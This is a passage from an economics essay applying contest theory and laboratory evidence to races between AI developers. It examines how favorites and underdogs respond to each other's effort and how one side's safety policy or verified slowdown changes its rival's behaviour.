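The commitment must also be hard to undo. This is easy for a favorite that wants to commit to high effort, since money already spent on research can't be unspent. It is harder for an underdog that wants to commit to low effort, because nothing stops it from spending more later. Once A has settled on 18.75 units, B would like to add another 5.6. If A expects this and can still change its mind, it won't reduce its effort. The order both sides prefer therefore depends on the harder commitment.

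### A public slowdown as a first move

An AI developer that announces a slowdown, and lets outsiders verify it, is trying to commit to low effort before its rivals choose. If the developer is the underdog, this can leave it better off even before counting any safety benefit. In the example, B does better by committing first to any effort between 2.8 and 11.1 than by choosing at the same time as A, and A responds by slowing down. But an announcement alone is not enough, because B would gain by secretly working harder than it promised. Inspectors would have to confirm that B has slowed down and that it can't quietly speed up again.

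The same publicity is a drawback for a favorite. Suppose A commits to an effort of 18 instead of 22.2. If B doesn't notice and stays at 11.1, A's payoff falls from 44.4 to 43.8. If B sees the commitment, it raises its effort to 12, and A's payoff falls to 42. Verification therefore increases A's loss from 0.6 to 2.4. A may still think the reduction in risk is worth that loss, but it would do much better if B committed to a slowdown first and A then slowed down in response.

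## Which contests keep this pattern, and which lose or reverse it?

Dixit proved his result for two families of formulas, and a real research race need not follow either. Without assuming a particular formula, Kirkegaard asked what makes the favorite respond to a rival's extra effort by working harder and the underdog respond by easing off. He found that many kinds of luck produce this pattern, as long as luck works the same way for both sides. The pattern can fail when the two sides improve in different ways, and it can reverse, for example when one side's work makes its rival's more productive.

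### A rival's performance as a bar to clear

In Kirkegaard's model, each side's effort produces a performance, and the better performance wins. More effort makes a good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the side that works less sometimes wins. In the lottery contest, for example, a side gets one random attempt per unit of effort, and its performance is its best attempt.

B's performance is the bar A must clear. One more unit of effort raises A's chance of clearing it, by an amount that depends on how high the bar is and how hard A is already working. Suppose each attempt scores between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. The table shows how much one more attempt adds to a side's chance of clearing the bar.

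| Height of the bar | Gain after 10 attempts | Gain after 20 attempts | Gain after 20 as a share of gain after 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 | 3.5 points | 1.2 points | 35% |
| 99 | 0.90 points | 0.82 points | 90% |

When the bar is at 90, a side that has made 20 attempts has probably cleared it already, so another attempt adds little. When the bar is at 99, all 20 attempts have probably failed, so the next one is worth almost as much as it would be after 10. Kirkegaard's condition is that the percentage in the last column rises with the height of the bar, which means that a higher bar increases the harder-working side's gain from extra effort relative to the other side's.

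Kirkegaard took the condition from the economists Chade and Swinkels, who studied problems with a single agent rather than contests. They wrote that, as far as they knew, the condition holds for every distribution economists commonly use.

### Why the condition is enough

When either contestant increases their effort, the other must perform better to win. Suppose A is working harder than B. A higher standard favors the harder worker, so the amount that extra effort adds to A's chance of winning holds up better when B increases effort than B's gain does when A increases effort. Because the two chances of winning sum to one, the changes in these gains must cancel out. So A's gain must rise and B's must fall.

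The formal proof follows the same steps. Let $F(t\mid e)$ be the probability that a side with effort $e$ performs no better than $t$, let $f$ be the matching density, and let a subscript $e$ mark a derivative with respect to effort. A wins with probability

$$p = \int F(t\mid y)\,f(t\mid x)\,dt.$$

B's extra effort changes A's gain in probability by

$$\int F_e(t\mid y)\,f_e(t\mid x)\,dt,$$

and A's extra effort changes B's gain by the same expression with $x$ and $y$ swapped. Kirkegaard's condition amounts to saying that $f_e/F_e$ rises with effort at every $t$. If $x$ is larger than $y$, this makes A's integrand larger than B's at every $t$, so A's integral is larger too. The two integrals sum to zero, so A's is positive and B's is negative. Effort is therefore a complement for the favorite and a substitute for the underdog at every pair of positive efforts with unequal odds.

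The result also covers contests that fit neither of Dixit's families. One example is a contest to make a product that needs two critical components and is only as good as the weaker one. In Kirkegaard's version, the number of attempts a side makes is its effort plus one, and its second-best attempt counts as its performance. With efforts of 22.2 and 11.1, A would win 73 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent in the lottery contest. The formula for the odds is much more complicated, but A still raises its effort when B does, and B still lowers its effort when A raises its own.

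The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Kirkegaard's example, performance is effort plus luck, and luck has a heavy tail, so enormous strokes of luck are fairly common. This violates the condition, but the favorite still raises its effort when the underdog does. Small differences in luck between the two sides remain more common than large ones, so an extra unit of effort still matters most when the efforts are close.

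Changes in the stakes also have the same direction throughout Kirkegaard's family, provided both sides are active in equilibrium:

- If winning becomes worth less to the underdog, both sides work less. In the lottery contest, lowering B's value from 50 to 40 reduces A's effort from 22.2 to 20.4 and B's from 11.1 to 8.2.
- If winning becomes worth more to the favorite, the favorite works more and the underdog less. Raising A's value from 100 to 150 brings the efforts to 28.1 and 9.4, and A's chance of winning rises to 75 percent.

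Kirkegaard found no such rule for total effort, which can rise or fall as the two sides become more unequal.

A limit on what one side can achieve can remove half of the hump-shaped best response. Suppose B can't get enough computing power to match even A's lowest possible impact. A is then the favorite however much effort each side makes, so A's best response only rises as B's effort increases, and B's only falls as A's effort increases.

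### When the two sides improve in different ways

The proof compares A and B within a single family of distributions, ranked from worse to better. Effort must move both sides up that same family, although one side may find it harder to move up or be unable to get as far as the other, as in the example of limited computing power. If the sides draw on different families, the condition may hold for each separately without guaranteeing that A's integrand is above B's.

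Real competitors often differ in how much their results vary. Kirkegaard mentions a product developer whose results vary more than a rival's because the developer thinks more unconventionally. In a research race, one side might be looking for a new idea while the other scales up a known method.

Suppose A searches for a breakthrough that arrives at random, at a rate of 4 percent a month, while B follows a plan that will succeed in exactly 20 months. A wins if its breakthrough comes before then, which has a probability of 55 percent. Raising its rate to 4.1 percent would add 0.89 percentage points to that chance. Now suppose B works harder and will finish in 18 months. A's chance falls to 51 percent, and raising its rate to 4.1 percent would add only 0.87 points. B's extra effort therefore gives A less reason to work hard, even though A is still the favorite.

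When B finishes earlier, A's extra effort has less time to pay off, but A is also more likely to need it, because A is less likely to have succeeded already. The loss of time matters more until A's chance of winning reaches 63 percent. If A's rate were 8 percent a month, its chance of winning against a 20-month plan would be 80 percent. If B then sped up to 18 months, the same small increase in A's rate would add 0.42 percentage points to A's chance of winning, up from 0.40.

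B's schedule is perfectly predictable, so this example falls just outside Kirkegaard's family of contests, which requires some luck on both sides. But the effect remains if B's monthly chance of success instead grows in proportion to the time it has spent. A's turning point is then at 58 percent, so A still backs off when it is only a slight favorite.

Kirkegaard proves that each side's best response still has at most one peak when the two sides draw on different families. As the rival's effort grows, the best response may rise and then fall, only rise, or only fall. But the peak need not come at even odds, so knowing which side is the favorite is no longer enough to predict how either side will respond.

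If the two sides improve in different ways, they don't necessarily both work hardest at even odds. This weakens the case for a common recommendation by economists, that an organizer who wants as much effort as possible should handicap the stronger side until the odds are even.

### An advantage on every front restores the link

Kirkegaard shows that Dixit's pattern holds in what he calls ordered contests. In these contests, when both sides exert equal effort, one side is more productive and its performance responds more to effort. That side also values the prize at least as much as its rival does and faces the same costs. If it has a strict advantage in responsiveness or value, then in equilibrium it works harder, is the favorite and treats its rival's effort as a complement.

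Whether a contest keeps this pattern can depend on the type of advantage. Suppose each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random return, plus luck that doesn't depend on effort. If A has a higher average return on effort and the sides are otherwise equal, the contest is ordered. If A instead has better luck, A performs better but has less need to work, and the weaker side may have the stronger incentive. The contest is then not ordered, so Kirkegaard's result no longer guarantees the pattern.

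A developer with better researchers, more computing power and more to gain from winning than its rival probably comes close to the ordered case, but one with better ideas and much less computing power may not.

Malueg and Yates (2005), in *Equilibria and comparative statics in two-player contests*, took the rule for winning as given instead of deriving it from performance. According to Kirkegaard, they focused on contests in which the odds depend only on the ratio of efforts, including contests that treat the two sides differently. They also found hump-shaped best responses, but their approach doesn't establish whether the favorite is the side that raises its effort when its rival does.

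The pattern can reverse when one side has to win more than once. Suppose a challenger, A, must beat the incumbent, B, in two lotteries, where each side's chance equals its share of the total effort and the same efforts count in both. If A puts in 21 units and B puts in 9, A wins each lottery with a probability of 70 percent and both with a probability of 49 percent, so B is a narrow favorite. If A then adds one unit, B's marginal gain falls from 3.27 to 3.25 percentage points per unit of effort. If B adds one unit instead, A's marginal gain rises from 1.40 to 1.41 points. The favorite therefore reduces its effort when the underdog does more, and the underdog increases its effort when the favorite does more, at least until A's chance of winning both lotteries falls below 44 percent.

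### Contests with no reaction at all

A side may also have no reason to respond to its rival's effort. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, studies contests in which effort affects only the chance that a side's performance is drawn from a good distribution rather than a bad one. For example, each side might search for a subcontractor to do the work. Searching harder makes a side more likely to find a good subcontractor but doesn't affect how good that subcontractor is.

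Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the two sides' chances of finding a good subcontractor, and let $w$ be the probability that a good one outperforms a bad one. If both sides hire from the same pool, A wins with probability

$$p = \tfrac12 + \left(w-\tfrac12\right)(q_A-q_B).$$

No term multiplies $q_A$ by $q_B$, so B's search doesn't affect what A gains from searching. Suppose $w$ is 90 percent. A good subcontractor then raises A's chance of winning by 40 points, from 50 to 90 percent if B's subcontractor is bad and from 10 to 50 percent if B's is good.

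Suppose that spending $x$ gives a side a $\sqrt{x}/10$ chance of finding a good subcontractor, and that winning is worth 100 to A and 50 to B. A then spends 4 and B spends 1, which makes A the favorite with a 54 percent chance of winning. Neither side would change its spending if the other spent less or more. In terms of the earlier condition, the comparison between a hard worker and a less active side is the same at every height of the bar.

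If the two sides hire from different pools, they can react to each other's effort, but Kirkegaard finds that each side's best response then moves in only one direction. That direction depends on the pool the side hires from, not on its odds of winning. Suppose A's good subcontractor almost always wins, while its bad one has an even chance against B's bad one and almost no chance against B's good one. Finding a good subcontractor then raises A's chance of winning by about 50 percentage points if B has a bad one and by about 100 if B has a good one. A therefore searches harder whenever B does, even if A is a heavy underdog.

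### When the signs swap

Kirkegaard also gives an example in which Dixit's pattern reverses. It uses a distribution, again from Chade and Swinkels, in which a higher bar hurts the hard-working side's gain relative to the other side's. When both sides have this distribution and choose efforts between 0 and 0.48, A wins with probability

$$p = \frac12 + \frac{x-y}{3} - \frac{xy(x-y)}{90}.$$

The cross-derivative is $(y-x)/45$, which is negative when A works harder than its rival. The rival's effort is therefore a strategic substitute for the favorite's own effort and a strategic complement to the underdog's.

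The effect is very small in this example, because B's effort can change A's gain from extra effort by at most 1 percent. If winning is worth 2 to A and A's cost is the square of its effort, A's best response is 0.3333 when B makes no effort, 0.3321 when their efforts are equal and 0.3323 when B makes its maximum effort. A's best response therefore follows a very shallow U instead of a hump. The example shows that the reversal is possible, but gives no reason to expect a large one.

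Sorokin and Matros built a model that can produce a larger reversal. They use the cubic formula

$$p = \frac12 + (x-y)\bigl(c-b(x+y)+axy\bigr),$$

and cut it off at 0 and 1 so that it remains a probability. Here $c$ is the return to effort near zero, $b$ controls how quickly that return declines, and $a$ controls how the two efforts interact. The cross-derivative is $2a(x-y)$. Sorokin and Matros chose a cubic because a simpler polynomial that treats both sides alike would always have a cross-derivative of zero.

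Setting $a=-1/90$, $b=0$ and $c=1/3$ gives Kirkegaard's example. Sorokin and Matros assume that $b$ is positive, so Kirkegaard's example lies on the boundary of their family.

They call a contest suppressive if $a$ is positive, which means that extra effort by the side already trying harder reduces what the other side gains from its own effort, as in the lottery contest. They call it empowering if $a$ is negative, which means that this extra effort increases the other side's gain. These labels describe the whole contest, whereas "complement" and "substitute" describe each side separately.

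Sorokin and Matros study equal rivals when both sides know each other's costs, but the formula also works with values of 100 and 50. In the table, only $a$ varies, with $c=0.03$ and $b=0.0005$ throughout. The last two columns show how much each side changes its effort per unit of a small increase in the other's effort.

| Type of contest | $a$ | A's effort | B's effort | A's chance | A's response to B | B's response to A |
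|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suppressive | 0.00001 | 23.3 | 8.6 | 74% | +0.35 | −0.55 |
| Neutral | 0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| Empowering | −0.00001 | 17.5 | 9.7 | 62% | −0.13 | +0.12 |

A is the favorite in all three contests, but when B works harder, A raises its effort in one, doesn't change it in another and lowers it in the third. A's effort is also lowest in the empowering contest. Sorokin and Matros explain a similar drop between equal rivals by noting that falling behind does less damage in that contest, so rivals gain less from working hard to stay ahead.

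### Knowledge that leaks to the rival

Sorokin and Matros use patent races to show what might determine the sign of $a$. When patents are strong, a firm that spends more on research gains exclusive control over the best line of work, which makes its rival's research less effective. When patents are weak, the same spending produces knowledge that spreads through imitation, reverse engineering, licensing and employees who change jobs. These spillovers can make the rival's research more effective, in which case the race is empowering.

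They give a similar example about recruiting talent. If a dominant technology firm trains newcomers and smaller firms then hire them away, more recruiting by the dominant firm makes its rivals' recruiting more productive. If small firms find and train the newcomers and the dominant firm hires them away, the effect is the opposite, as it is with small and large football clubs.

These stories are plausible, but Sorokin and Matros do not derive the sign of $a$ from a model of how knowledge spreads. They also say they don't claim to have identified the mechanism in any particular industry. Adding leaks to the lottery contest shows that spillovers alone don't guarantee a reversal.

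Suppose a quarter of A's effort also counts toward B's impact, which becomes $y+0.25x$. If A values winning at 100 and B values it at 50, A's equilibrium effort falls from 22.2 to 16.3, B's falls from 11.1 to 8.2, and A's chance of winning falls from 67 to 57 percent. But A's response to an extra unit of effort from B rises from $+0.5$ to $+0.6$, and B's response to an extra unit from A goes from $-0.25$ to $-0.38$. The spillover strengthens Dixit's pattern because B gets some of the benefit of A's extra effort without doing more itself.

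Suppose instead that A's work multiplies the impact of all of B's effort. The odds are then the same as in a logit contest without leaks in which A's effort has less impact. As long as working harder improves A's own chance of winning, the favorite still responds to a rival's extra effort by working harder, and the underdog responds by working less.

The pattern reverses only if the leak raises the productivity of B's next unit of effort much more than it raises the impact of B's existing work. When A has a two-thirds chance of winning, a 1 percent increase in A's impact normally lowers B's gain from extra effort by a third of a percent. To reverse this, a leak that adds nothing to B's existing impact must make B's next unit of effort more than a third of a percent more productive. If the leak also adds to B's existing impact, the next unit's productivity must rise by even more.

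Copying between AI developers could lead B to do either less or more when A works harder. If B can train its model to imitate the outputs of A's model, it gets a finished capability without doing the research. This resembles getting a quarter of A's effort for free, so B would still tend to cut back when A does more. But if A publishes a method that is useful only to developers who run large experiments of their own, A's progress could make B's next experiment more valuable, and B might then work harder when A does.

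If copying mainly delivers finished capabilities, a small slowdown by the favorite should still speed up the underdog, as in the lottery contest. If copying mainly makes further research more productive, and this effect is strong enough to reverse both responses, a small slowdown by the favorite would slow the underdog too, while a small slowdown by the underdog would speed up the favorite. Knowing that developers copy each other is therefore not enough to predict how they would respond. It would be more useful to know whether a lagging developer spends more or less on its own research after it gains access to a rival's work.

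### A patent race in which everyone pushes back

In Vives's patent race, mentioned earlier, every firm works harder when its rivals do. Two sides can't both respond this way if the prize is fixed, one side or the other always wins it, and what each side spends depends only on its own effort. Both can respond this way if firms pay for research month by month and stop as soon as one of them wins. A rival's extra effort then shortens the race, so a firm that raises its monthly budget pays the higher amount for less time. The rival's effort also makes the raise add less to the firm's chance of winning, but the saving can outweigh this, and both the favorite and the underdog benefit from it.

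## Do people in contests behave this way?

Experiments give some support to Dixit's result for underdogs. When a stronger rival commits to a large effort, many underdogs cut back, though a sizable minority work harder. There is much less evidence that favorites work harder when an underdog does. The discouragement effect, in which people try less when their chances fall, also predicts that underdogs will cut back, so only evidence about favorites can distinguish it from Dixit's explanation.

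A direct test would fix a player's prize and costs, vary only the rival's effort, and record the response. Most contest experiments measure other things, such as how much effort people put in or who chooses to move first. A player can spend far more than theory predicts and still respond to the rival in the predicted direction, or spend the predicted amount and not respond at all.

The predicted responses are also small. In the lottery contest with values of 100 and 50, if B's effort rises from 8 to 14, A's best response rises only from 20.3 to 23.4. If A's effort rises from 19 to 25, B's best response falls from 11.8 to 10.4.

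### Unequal contests in the laboratory

In *Favorites and Underdogs*, Shogren and Baik (1992) let the favorite move first. Favorites committed to more effort than they would spend in the simultaneous equilibrium, as Dixit predicted, and underdogs often chose their best response. The result for favorites is about their level of effort, not how it changes with a rival's effort. The result for underdogs comes closer to testing that change.

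Fonseca (2009), in *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests*, compared simultaneous and sequential contests with 120 participants, 30 in each of four versions. They played 30 rounds, each against a randomly chosen opponent, for a prize of 200 units of experimental money. In the unequal contests, each unit spent put seven balls in a bag for the strong player and three for the weak player. The computer then drew one ball to pick the winner. The table compares the predicted efforts with the average efforts over the last ten rounds, when players had some experience.

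| Contest | Player | Predicted effort | Average effort |
|:---|:---|---:|---:|
| Equal, simultaneous | Both | 50 | 85 |
| Unequal, simultaneous | Strong | 42 | 62 |
| Unequal, simultaneous | Weak | 42 | 61 |
| Equal, sequential | First mover | 50 | 80 |
| Unequal, sequential | Strong first mover | 86 | 64 |

Players spent too much in the simultaneous contests, but inequality between players reduced effort as predicted, and strong and weak players spent almost the same amount. These results are evidence only about how much players spent. The strong player's effort became more productive at the same time as the weak player's became less productive, so we can't tell how much of the change in spending was a response to the rival.

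The theory's predictions were less accurate in the sequential contest. In theory, a strong player who moves first should spend 86, just enough to make the weak player give up. On average, strong first movers spent 64, not significantly more than strong players in the simultaneous contest. So Fonseca didn't find the extra commitment that Shogren and Baik did.

The replies of weak players who moved second come closest to testing the slope. Their best response is 42 if the strong player spends 42, 27 if the strong player spends 60, and 0 if the strong player spends 86. In about four in ten observations from the last ten rounds, the strong player spent between 60 and 100 and the weak player replied with little or nothing. But many other weak players replied with very large efforts, and the average reply was above the best response. The typical reply missed the best response by 45 units, which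 lowered the weak player's expected payoff by 17 units.

Some underdogs therefore back off, while others fight. Because the underdog never moved first, the experiment could not show whether a favorite responds to an underdog's extra effort with more effort of its own.

Fonseca contrasts these results with an experiment by Weimann, Yang and Vogt (2000), in which two equal players moved in sequence and Tullock's power $r$ was 8. At that power, a first mover should be able to drive its rival out with one large commitment. But second movers often answered a large effort with an equally large one, and both players lost money on average. This experiment did record responses to a rival's effort, but it is a poor test of the small adjustments in Dixit's result, because the players were equally strong and theory predicts that the second mover will drop out abruptly at such a high power.

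According to *Contests with sequential moves* (2024), there are still few experiments on sequential contests, although the literature on contests in general is vast.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports a more recent experiment on patent races that unfold over time. It varied whether players started tied or with one ahead, and how far they were from the target. Average effort was highest when the two players were tied, which fits the idea that effort matters most when a contest is close. However, a change of position alters a player's own prospects as well as the rival's behavior, so comparing effort across positions doesn't isolate how players respond to a rival's effort.

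### Who chooses to go first?

In *Endogenous Timing in a Gaming Tournament*, Baik, Cherry and colleagues (1999) let people choose when to move, which tests the prediction that the underdog goes first. In the main version, 170 of 208 choices (82 percent) matched the theory. Most of the mistakes were timing mistakes by players who failed to reach the tournament's second round.

Players with more time to think made the predicted choice in 78 percent of decisions (745 of 960), compared with 62 percent (595 of 960) for players with less time. These results support the theory's account of the order of moves, but they do not isolate how much a favorite changed its effort when an underdog changed its own.

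### Why overspending complicates the test

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) report in their survey, *Experimental Research on Contests*, that people in lottery contests regularly spend more than the equilibrium amount, as Fonseca's players did, and that individual efforts vary more than theory predicts. In an earlier survey, Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015) found less overspending in tournaments where the best performance wins outright than in lotteries. Possible explanations for overspending include mistakes, slow learning, a wish to do better than the opponent, and the pleasure of winning.

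The explanation matters because it changes the response that theory predicts. Suppose each side in the running example gets enjoyment worth an extra 50 from winning. Their values are now 150 for A and 100 for B, so A spends 36 and B spends 24. The odds are closer, and each side responds less to the other's effort. The slope of A's best response falls from $+0.5$ to $+0.25$, and B's goes from $-0.25$ to $-0.17$.

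An experimenter who knows only the cash prizes of 100 and 50 would wrongly expect A to barely react to a small change in B's spending from 24, because with a value of 100, A's best response peaks when B spends 25. If A did react, the experimenter might reject the theory even though A was following it.

An underdog who enjoys winning enough may put in so much extra effort that they become the favorite, which reverses the predicted responses. Researchers testing the prediction therefore have to classify players by their odds of winning at the efforts both players actually choose, rather than by the strength each was assigned.

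The wide spread of efforts is just as much of a problem. In Fonseca's last ten simultaneous rounds, strong players' efforts had a standard deviation of 40, equivalent to 20 if the prize were 100 instead of 200. The response predicted earlier for A is an increase of only 3.1, from 20.3 to 23.4. If each player made a single decision, an experiment would need roughly 650 players in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase. It would be much cheaper to ask each player how they would respond to several possible efforts by the rival.

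Chowdhury and colleagues describe a pattern that looks like both halves of Dixit's result. In very unequal contests, weaker players may become discouraged and put in less effort, which can lead stronger players to put in less too. Several experiments find that weaker players are affected more. This agrees with the running example, in which the underdog's percentage response is twice the favorite's. But comparisons of equal and unequal contests usually have the same weakness as Fonseca's, because more than the rival's effort differs between the contests.

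### Evidence from sport

Sport has higher stakes and more experienced competitors, but effort is harder to observe. Boyd and Boyd (1995) studied track and field events at the 1992 Summer Olympics. Economists cite their results to support the prediction that the underdog commits first, so this evidence is also about the order of moves.

The best-known field study of discouragement is *Quitters Never Win* (2011), in which the economist Jennifer Brown compared professional golf tournaments with and without Tiger Woods. Other golfers scored worse when Woods played, which Brown interpreted as reduced effort against a superstar. Connolly and Rendleman later reexamined the evidence and argued that the result depended on the choice of statistical method.

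Even if Brown is right, the result concerns golfers who were underdogs against Woods. It fits the underdog's half of Dixit's result and the discouragement effect equally well. Evidence for the favorite's half would have to show that Woods tried harder when a challenger improved but was still the underdog. Golf scores are also an imperfect measure of effort, since a player trying just as hard might take more risks to catch Woods and score worse as a result. And a tournament has many competitors, whereas Dixit's result is about two.

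A favorite may also hold back for reasons mostly unrelated to its current rival. *Early round upsets and championship blowouts* (Harbaugh and Klumpp, 2004) analyzes a tournament with two semi-finals and a final, in which each player has a fixed amount of effort to split between the two rounds. The favorite will probably meet a tougher opponent in the final, so it saves more effort than the underdog does.

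In one of their examples, a favorite's effort is four times as effective as an underdog's. Favorites use 40 percent of their effort in the semi-final and underdogs use 53 percent, which raises the chance of an upset from 20 to 25 percent. If a favorite then meets an underdog in the final, the favorite has more effort left, and its chance of winning is 84 percent rather than 80.

Harbaugh and Klumpp tested this with American college basketball. Until 1969, teams in the national men's tournament played regional semi-finals and finals on consecutive days. The organizers then added a rest day, which reduced the need to save energy. Upsets became less common, and the favorites' average winning margin in the semi-finals rose by about five points, even though teams were becoming more evenly matched over the long run.

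This is good evidence that teams save effort when they have to, although other changes around 1969 could have contributed. It is consistent with Dixit's result, which concerns how a side responds to a rival, not which side works harder. But it shows that an observer could easily misread a favorite's low effort. For example, a developer saving its computing power for a later model could appear to be easing off in response to a rival's slowdown.

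### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what makes people take risks in a technology race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to join studies. After dropouts and exclusions, their main analysis covered 338 participants, 44 percent of them from South Africa.

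Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. The choices also paid small amounts immediately. Each player got 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe therefore paid 1.4 more in the round, whatever the rival did.

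The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner or a tied player, but not a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

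The table shows how often each group chose Unsafe from the second round on, and the expected earnings of players who make the same choice every round.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

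Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. Willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict who would choose Unsafe either. People chose Unsafe significantly more often when the maximum risk was 10 percent. However, the researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

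The rival's previous choice was the strongest predictor in the main analysis. In the simplest version that includes past choices, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 70 percent of the time if the rival had just done so. In another version, which accounted for each pair's general tendency toward Unsafe choices, the increase was from 50 to about 57 percent for a player whose own last choice was Safe, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than responses to the rival.

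The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The clearest effect appears after a round in which both players chose Safe. In the fullest version of the analysis, being one step further behind after such a round would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 57 percent. This result is barely statistically significant, and not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice.

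After a round in which both players chose Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and being one step further behind would lower a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 45 percent. On average across all these situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if position mattered at all. This may be partly because choosing Unsafe had put them ahead, and people who chose it in the first round tended to keep choosing it.

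All of the findings about position and the rival's behavior come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned, and they warn that these are associations, not estimates of cause and effect. Formal models support the idea that laggards gamble, but theory sometimes favors risky tactics for the leader too, as in the laboratory tournament Lee and Wang designed for *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback* (2012). Players in that tournament followed the theory 78 percent of the time.

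To explain the copying, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four types of player. One always chooses Safe, one always chooses Unsafe, and the other two copy the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only stable strategy is to start with Safe and then copy. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, a player using this strategy falls half a step behind, so it loses the race but avoids the risk of a setback. The model reproduces the broad differences between the groups, but it fits best when players' choices are very noisy.

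The experiment doesn't test Dixit's result directly. Unsafe development is faster, but it costs nothing up front and pays more in the round. Players also meet repeatedly, so they can reward or punish a rival's last choice. Still, one estimate is relevant because it compares how strongly leaders and laggards react to a rival's Unsafe choice. If Unsafe choices worked like effort in Dixit's contests, leaders would respond by choosing Unsafe more often and laggards by choosing it less often. Leaders did appear to react more strongly when they had chosen Safe in the previous round, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Laggards who were one step behind also tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe instead of backing off.

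### What a laboratory game can show about companies and states

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can set the prize and the costs, and change one thing at a time. Outside the laboratory, they rarely know what winning is worth to each side or how much effort each side is making. If people don't respond to an incentive even in an experiment, where the incentive is clear, there is reason to doubt that it alone will change how a company or a state behaves.

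But the size of a response is unlikely to be the same in real AI development. The experimental AI race had a prize of £2, lasted about nine rounds and put only the winner's own earnings at risk. A real accident could also harm the losing developer and everyone else, which might make a laggard more cautious about a rival's speed or more willing to cooperate. Companies and states make decisions through committees, budgets and advisers, and they can negotiate with each other.

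It isn't clear whether these differences make organizations behave more as the theory predicts. Baik, Cherry and colleagues found that time to think improved people's choices, and a large developer has far more time and expertise than a participant in an experiment. But Chowdhury and colleagues cite experiments on multi-stage contests in which overspending did not shrink with experience, although it usually does in simpler contests. If leaders of companies or states value winning for its own sake, better analysis won't remove that motive.

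A useful next experiment would have the underdog commit first to one of several effort levels, then measure how much effort the favorite chooses in response, keeping the favorite's prize and costs the same. A second version, in which a safety rule lowers the underdog's effort, would show whether people respond to the reason for a slowdown as well as its size.

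## If one side adopts a safety policy, does its rival speed up or slow down?

If only the favorite adopts a modest safety policy, the underdog speeds up a little, but if only the underdog adopts it, the favorite slows down too. In a lottery contest, total effort falls even in the first case, because the underdog's extra effort makes up for only part of the favorite's slowdown.

### One policy, three cases

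In the running example, winning is worth 100 to A and 50 to B. Suppose A, the favorite, is also the leader, and a safety policy requires tests and security measures that raise the cost of a unit of effort from 1 to 1.25. This lowers the effective value of winning to 80 for A if A adopts the policy, or to 40 for B if B does. The table shows the resulting equilibria. The payoffs leave out any benefit from lower risk.

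| Who adopts the policy | A's effort | B's effort | Total effort | A's chance | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 67% | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| A (leader) only | 18.9 | 11.8 | 30.8 | 62% | 37.9 | 7.4 |
| B (laggard) only | 20.4 | 8.2 | 28.6 | 71% | 51.0 | 4.1 |
| Both | 17.8 | 8.9 | 26.7 | 67% | 44.4 | 5.6 |

When only A adopts the policy, A cuts its effort by 3.3 units and B adds 0.7, which offsets about a fifth of A's cut. A's chance of winning drops from 67 to 62 percent. Its expected payoff falls by 6.6, but 5.1 of that comes from the higher costs and would occur even if B didn't change its effort.

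When only B adopts the policy, B cuts its effort by 2.9 units and A cuts its effort by 1.8. Total effort falls by 4.8, compared with 2.6 when only A adopts it, even though B is the smaller side. When both adopt it, each cuts its effort by a fifth and the odds don't change.

Total effort in the lottery contest is

$$\frac{V_A V_B}{V_A+V_B},$$

which falls whenever either effective value falls. A policy that only raises costs therefore can't increase total effort in this contest, whichever side adopts it.

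The direction of a small response depends on whether the responding side is the favorite or the underdog, regardless of which side has the better technology. When its rival reduces its effort, a favorite does the same, while an underdog increases its effort. In an earlier example, B led with a head start of 5 units, but A was the favorite because it valued the prize twice as much. If B adopts the policy there, its effort falls from 6.1 to 3.2. A is behind but is still the favorite, so its effort also falls, from 22.2 to 20.4.

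Kirkegaard argues that a regulator who wants more effort, such as an employer running a promotion contest, should improve the underdog's incentives, because both sides then work harder. By the same logic, a regulator who wants less effort would do best to weaken the underdog's incentives. This is awkward for AI safety, because the leader may be the only developer the regulator can reach.

The incentive to respond is again weak. If A adopts the policy and B stays at 11.1 units instead of moving to 11.8, B gives up less than 0.02 in expected payoff.

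### Why budgets can mislead

After A adopts the policy, it makes 18.9 units of effort at a cost of 1.25 each, so its spending rises from 22.2 to 23.7. Someone who tracked only the leader's spending would conclude that the policy had made the leader race harder.

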